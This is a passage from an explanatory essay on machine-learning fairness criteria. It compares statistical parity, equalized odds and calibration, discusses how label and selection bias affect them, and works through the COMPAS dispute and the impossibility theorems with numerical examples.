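| Statistical parity | Acceptance rate overall | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost 7.2 per cent of the maximum profit and parity 30.2 per cent. With the race-blind threshold, black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did, while under parity they found it easier. These figures are more useful for illustrating the criteria than for predicting a real lender's losses. Hardt's group counted default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan, because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

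### What if the labels are biased?

Equalized odds has the same form as the conditional parity of the 2011 paper. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* points out that the label becomes the conditioning variable. In the terms of Žliobaitė and colleagues, the label is the explanatory attribute, so any difference between groups in the labels counts as explained.

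Calders and his co-authors would have had good reason to reject that choice, because they assumed that people with the same value of the explanatory attribute are equally capable. Biased labels violate this assumption. In their simulation of university admission, women need a higher test score than men, so a rejected woman may be better qualified than an accepted man.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce discrimination in its labels. In Example 2 of the 2011 paper, both programmes favour men by 10 percentage points. A classifier that copies every label has a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds while keeping all 10 points of bad discrimination.

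Now suppose another classifier reproduces the labels as corrected by local massaging. It accepts all 190 women whose original label was positive and 50 whose original label was negative, and it rejects 50 of the 410 men whose original label was positive. Measured against the original labels, its true positive rates are 100 per cent for women and 88 per cent for men, and its false positive rates are 6 per cent for women and zero for men. By the standard of equalized odds, the corrected classifier therefore appears biased against men, even though the discriminatory one passes.

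Hardt and colleagues warned that measurements of the target variable may be "unreliable or biased", and said that satisfying their criterion does not prove a system fair. Their second objection to parity is therefore strong when the label is an event such as a default, but weak when it is a manager's decision. It applies to Calders' census experiments, where the label is a person's income, but not to his group's main example, an employment bureau.

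### Testing the reply

Label bias does not automatically justify parity, as Calders later helped to show. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world whose data a biased process has distorted, and ask whether a fairness constraint on the distorted data recovers the fair model. They consider label bias, which flips labels at rates that depend only on a person's group and true label, and selection bias, which leaves the labels alone but drops records at rates that depend only on those same two factors. Their example of possible selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily.

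If the fair world satisfies parity and only label bias has occurred, reducing the parity gap moves a model towards the fair model. Label bias leaves the people in the data and their attributes unchanged, so the fair model's parity gap is also zero on the biased data.

Selection bias breaks this link. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women are qualified, and a degree identifies them perfectly. If half of the qualified women are missing from the records, a fair model that accepts everyone with a degree will accept 50 per cent of the recorded men and 33 per cent of the recorded women. Making the two rates equal would make the model worse.

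Even when the labels are biased, the fair world may not satisfy parity. One of the paper's invented datasets has these numbers of positive labels:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

At each degree level, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, as if someone had rejected a random third of the women who deserved a positive label. Favier and colleagues prove that the kind of label bias they study could not have produced these data from a world with parity. It could have produced them from a world in which sex makes no difference among people with the same degree. Reversing the bias would give 15 of the 37 women a positive label, or 41 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of the men. Imposing parity would therefore overcorrect, as the 2011 paper had warned, and conditioning on the degree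 would be right. But the 2011 formula would still give the wrong rates. Because it assumes that bias helps men as much as it harms women, it would average their rates and accept 62.5 per cent of people with a master's degree, when the fair rate is 75 per cent.

Favier and colleagues also tested five classifiers on artificial data with parity built in, adding increasing amounts of each bias and repeating the experiment ten times. They trained the classifiers on the biased data and evaluated them on the fair data. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if its predictions reveal the sensitive attribute, did best under label bias but harmed one of the groups under selection bias. Reweighing, which Calders' group had introduced in 2009, turned out to assume a form of selection bias, not label bias. It performed poorly even under selection bias, and Favier and colleagues could only guess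 that the type of classifier was the cause.

Later experiments confirm that biased labels seriously harm fairness and that evaluations can hide the harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. Unfairness grew with the share of changed labels in every experiment, and label bias had a much larger effect than underrepresentation of the group. On several datasets, including the census data Calders used, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell while the other group's stayed stable. Equal opportunity can therefore expose label bias if evaluators have clean labels.

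Without clean labels, the same kind of check can show a gap shrinking when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies programs that outline objects in images, with outlines as the labels. On a set of face images, the researchers raised label corruption from 50 to 75 per cent. The gap in performance between subgroups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the clean ones. The task is far from hiring or lending, but as in Example 2, the problem is that the evaluation uses the same faulty labels as the training.

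Parity constraints do not always correct bias either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations with biased data in which no mitigation technique removed all the historical bias. Each improved some measures of group fairness and worsened others.

### Calders' later view

By the time of *How to be fair?*, Calders no longer presented parity mainly as a constraint to impose with the least loss of accuracy. Favier and colleagues call that approach the "legal constraint framework" and consider it inadequate, because legal discrimination has no strict mathematical definition. They also call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false, since researchers usually measure both on biased data.

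They criticise the habit of choosing a metric, minimising it and declaring the model fair, and write that "blindly improving a fairness measure may not necessarily lead to an ethical solution". Here they concede much of what Dwork's group had argued. But they treat parity as an assumption about what a fair world would look like, rather than replacing it with equalized odds. Parity is at one end of a range of conditional parities, and at the other end the label may depend on every attribute except the sensitive one.

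Data can rule out some of these assumptions, as in the example with degrees, but usually can't narrow them down to one. Favier and colleagues found that when one biased process could explain the data, several others could too, each implying different thresholds for the groups. Choosing among them requires knowledge from outside the data about how the bias arose.

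## What do the impossibility results show about parity and its alternatives?

Parity compares all members of one group with all members of another, and equalized odds compares people with the same label. A third criterion, calibration within groups, compares people with the same score. A score is calibrated if, among the people in each group who receive a score of v, a fraction v have the positive label. If a bank's model gives some women and some men a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 70 per cent of those women and 70 per cent of those men should repay. In 2016 several researchers proved that calibration and equal error rates conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

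### The dispute over COMPAS

The proofs grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Here the "positive" label is reoffending, the bad outcome. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

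In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The error rates below come from the paper's short first version (2016). The last row and the figure of 62 per cent above it follow from the other numbers.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk rating, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
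| Low-risk rating, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a high-risk rating | 62% | 59% |
| High-risk rating, among all defendants | 59% | 34% |

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the facts. They were looking at different rows.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova explained the pattern with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

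FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

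Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, where the base rate is 50 per cent, the tool flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and 100 of the 500 others, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. In the second, where the base rate is 20 per cent, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 others, so the false positive rate is 5 per cent.

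Some measure must differ between groups, and Chouldechova compared the options. Equalising both PPV and the false positive rate on the COMPAS data would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ. The error rates matter most when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If judges gave the maximum sentence to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else, black defendants who would not have reoffended would on average serve longer than white ones, by 22 per cent of the difference between the maximum and minimum.

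Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They showed that calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Balance for the positive class means that people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people with a negative label. Together, the two balance conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.

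The proof is short. Take a group of N people, μ of whom have the positive label. Calibration makes the scores in the group add up to μ. Let x be the average score of the people with a negative label and y the average score of those with a positive one. Then:

(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N and rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), where p = μ/N is the base rate. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions, although such a score does not distinguish between people.

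The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms, and it holds regardless of how the labels arose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they could not all hold at once.

### Where parity comes in

Neither main impossibility theorem is about parity. Chouldechova's first version does not discuss parity or cite Calders. In the full version, Chouldechova defines parity, cites Calders and Verwer's 2010 paper, and describes parity as well suited to employment or admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending and leaves it aside. That objection hardly counts against Calders, whose group's main example was an employment bureau.

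Kleinberg and colleagues also cite Calders' work when they introduce parity. They acknowledge that parity is sometimes a central goal or a legal requirement, but they set it aside as "often neither feasible nor desirable" across the wider range of classification tasks. Their examples are criminal risk, online advertising and medical diagnosis. The medical example is the clearest. If a disease is more common among men than women, a test that gave both the same average probability of having it would mislead doctors.

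For scores, parity means that the two groups have the same average. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, so it must violate parity when the base rates differ. Parity also conflicts with the two balance conditions together. If p is a group's base rate, and x and y are the average scores of its negative and positive members, the group's average score is (1 − p)x + py. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the groups' averages differ by the difference in base rates times (y − x). With unequal base rates, parity therefore fails unless x = y.

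That second conflict has an exception that Kleinberg and colleagues do not mention. If y equals x, so that people with positive and negative labels have the same average score, parity and both balance conditions hold. Yes-or-no decisions that meet this condition do no better than a lottery. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a general version for all three pairs of criteria, in which parity and equal error rates apply to the whole distribution of scores, not just to averages.

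| Criteria required together | What satisfies both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Parity and equal error rates | Only a score unrelated to the label |
| Equal error rates and calibration | Only a perfect predictor |
| Parity and calibration | Nothing |

Parity can coexist with equal opportunity, the weaker criterion that Hardt's group proposed. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women would repay a loan. A bank that could identify them perfectly might lend to all 700 and to 300 other women. Both groups would have a 50% acceptance rate, and everyone who would repay would get a loan. The drawback is that the bank would also lend to 300 women who would default, but to no men who would default.

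### Base rates from biased records

All these conflicts depend on unequal base rates, so it matters whether the recorded base rates are right. Chouldechova raised this as a key limitation of the COMPAS analysis, because the data show only whom the police caught reoffending. According to the FBI statistics she cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 per cent of each group reoffended, and police caught 85 per cent of the black reoffenders and 65 per cent of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, as the COMPAS records do, even though the true rates were equal.

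In that case parity, calibration and equal error rates would be compatible when measured against actual offending, and would appear to conflict only because of the records. The same can happen in admissions. In Example 2 of the 2011 paper on conditional discrimination, correcting for the bias shrinks the difference in base rates from 22 points to 12.

### Does conditioning escape the conflict?

In Example 1 of the same paper, each programme treats the sexes alike, but most women apply to the more selective one. The example allows a simple test that Žliobaitė and colleagues did not carry out. If each applicant's score is their programme's acceptance rate, 0.2 for medicine and 0.4 for computer science, then men and women applying to the same programme get the same score, as conditional non-discrimination requires. The score is also calibrated, because among both women and men, 20 per cent of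 those with a score of 0.2 were accepted, as were 40 per cent of those with a score of 0.4.

But the score fails both balance conditions, because women have lower average scores than men among both accepted and rejected applicants. Of the 240 accepted women, 160 applied for medicine and 80 for computer science, so their average score is (160 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.4) / 240 ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.38 for accepted men. Rejected women average 0.23 and rejected men 0.35. Conditioning is therefore still subject to the theorem, and it satisfies calibration but not balance.

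Men and women have the same base rate within each programme, so there is no conflict there. More generally, Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that men and women with the same explanatory attribute are equally capable, which removes the conflict among people who share that attribute. The conflict returns when someone compares all accepted women with all accepted men. Whether that comparison reveals unfairness depends on whether the choice of programme is a good explanation for the difference.

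When the labels are biased, conditioning is consistent with calibration to the corrected labels, but not to the recorded ones. In Example 2, the corrected rate for medicine is 20 per cent, while the recorded rates are 15 per cent for women and 25 per cent for men. An auditor who trusted the records would call a score of 20 per cent for every applicant miscalibrated, because it would be too high for women and too low for men.

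Chouldechova also applied conditioning to the COMPAS data to see whether criminal history explained the difference in false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. These attributes explain part of the gap, if one accepts them as explanations.

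### Why statistics alone can't settle it

Hardt and colleagues call a fairness criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of the label, the group and the prediction, as parity, calibration and equalized odds do. They proved that no oblivious criterion can be used to decide which explanations to accept, by constructing two situations that such criteria cannot distinguish.

In the first situation, a lender knows two things about each applicant. One, such as the language spoken at home, indicates the applicant's group but has no other bearing on repayment. The other, such as financial history, is related to the group only through whether the applicant will repay. The most accurate score combines the two and so rates some applicants lower because of their group. In the second situation, the lender knows each applicant's income, which differs between the groups and directly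 determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score uses income alone, which seems much less objectionable.

Hardt's group chose the probabilities so that the two scores have the same joint statistics with group and repayment. In both situations, about 88 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other repay. Any oblivious criterion is therefore met by both scores or by neither. Both fail equalized odds and parity, but both satisfy calibration, meaning that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in either group.

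But equalized odds requires very different remedies in the two situations. In the first, the lender only has to ignore language. In the second, it has to adjust the income score up or down according to the applicant's group, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a form of "corrective discrimination". Even seeing all the features would not help tell the situations apart without an assumption about what the features mean or what causes what.

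An explanatory attribute supplies such an assumption. If the law accepts income as an explanation in the second situation, the 2011 measure detects no bad discrimination, because applicants with the same income receive the same score. If the law accepts financial history as an explanation in the first situation, the measure detects bad discrimination, because applicants with the same history receive different scores depending on their group. The measure can distinguish the two situations only because someone has decided which features are legitimate.

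### How much do the conflicts matter in practice?

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate versions of their three conditions still require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) contains a similar result, in which the impossibility weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen. But its bound is not meant to be tight, so it is a poor guide to how closely an organisation could satisfy the constraints together.

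In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. The count rose from 3,640 when the rates had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

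These combinations are arithmetically possible, but they don't come from trained models. Bell and colleagues therefore searched five real datasets for lists of people to select that would roughly equalise all three rates, with errors making up 30 per cent of each list. For predicting employment in New York, where the base rates were 44 per cent for women and 49 per cent for men, they found suitable lists of every size they tried. For predicting diabetes risk, with base rates of 90 and 45 per cent, only lists covering 5 to 10 per cent of patients worked. For a Ukrainian language exam they found none, although the base rates were only a few points apart, at 4 and 11 per cent. They found the task easier when base rates were close to 50 per cent. Their search used the true labels, so it shows that a suitable selection exists but not that a learning algorithm could find it.

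*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires the scores to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them to have equal error rates, so no single output has to satisfy both conditions. But if the two groups' base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that positive decisions will still be correct at different rates for the two groups.

Unlike these three papers, Matsui Smola and Smola relax parity. They prove that the gap between two groups' average scores, plus the difference between their average calibration errors, must be at least as large as the gap in base rates. Suppose an organisation tolerates a 5-point gap in average scores and a 5-point calibration error in each group. The errors can go in opposite directions, so this allows a base-rate gap of up to 15 points. The base-rate gap is 13.2 points in their version of the COMPAS data, just within that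 limit, but 19.9 points in the census data that Calders' group used, which exceeds it.

The conflict between parity and equal error rates can be much milder. Matsui Smola and Smola's bound for this pair is the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates, so a weak predictor creates only a weak conflict. On Chouldechova's figures, if black defendants had the same error rates as white ones, COMPAS would rate 38 per cent of them high-risk, compared with 34 per cent of white defendants. The parity gap would fall from about 25 points to less than 4. However, 70 per cent of the black defendants rated high-risk would reoffend, compared with 59 per cent of the white ones. On these data, equalized odds and parity are nearly compatible, and both conflict mainly with calibration.
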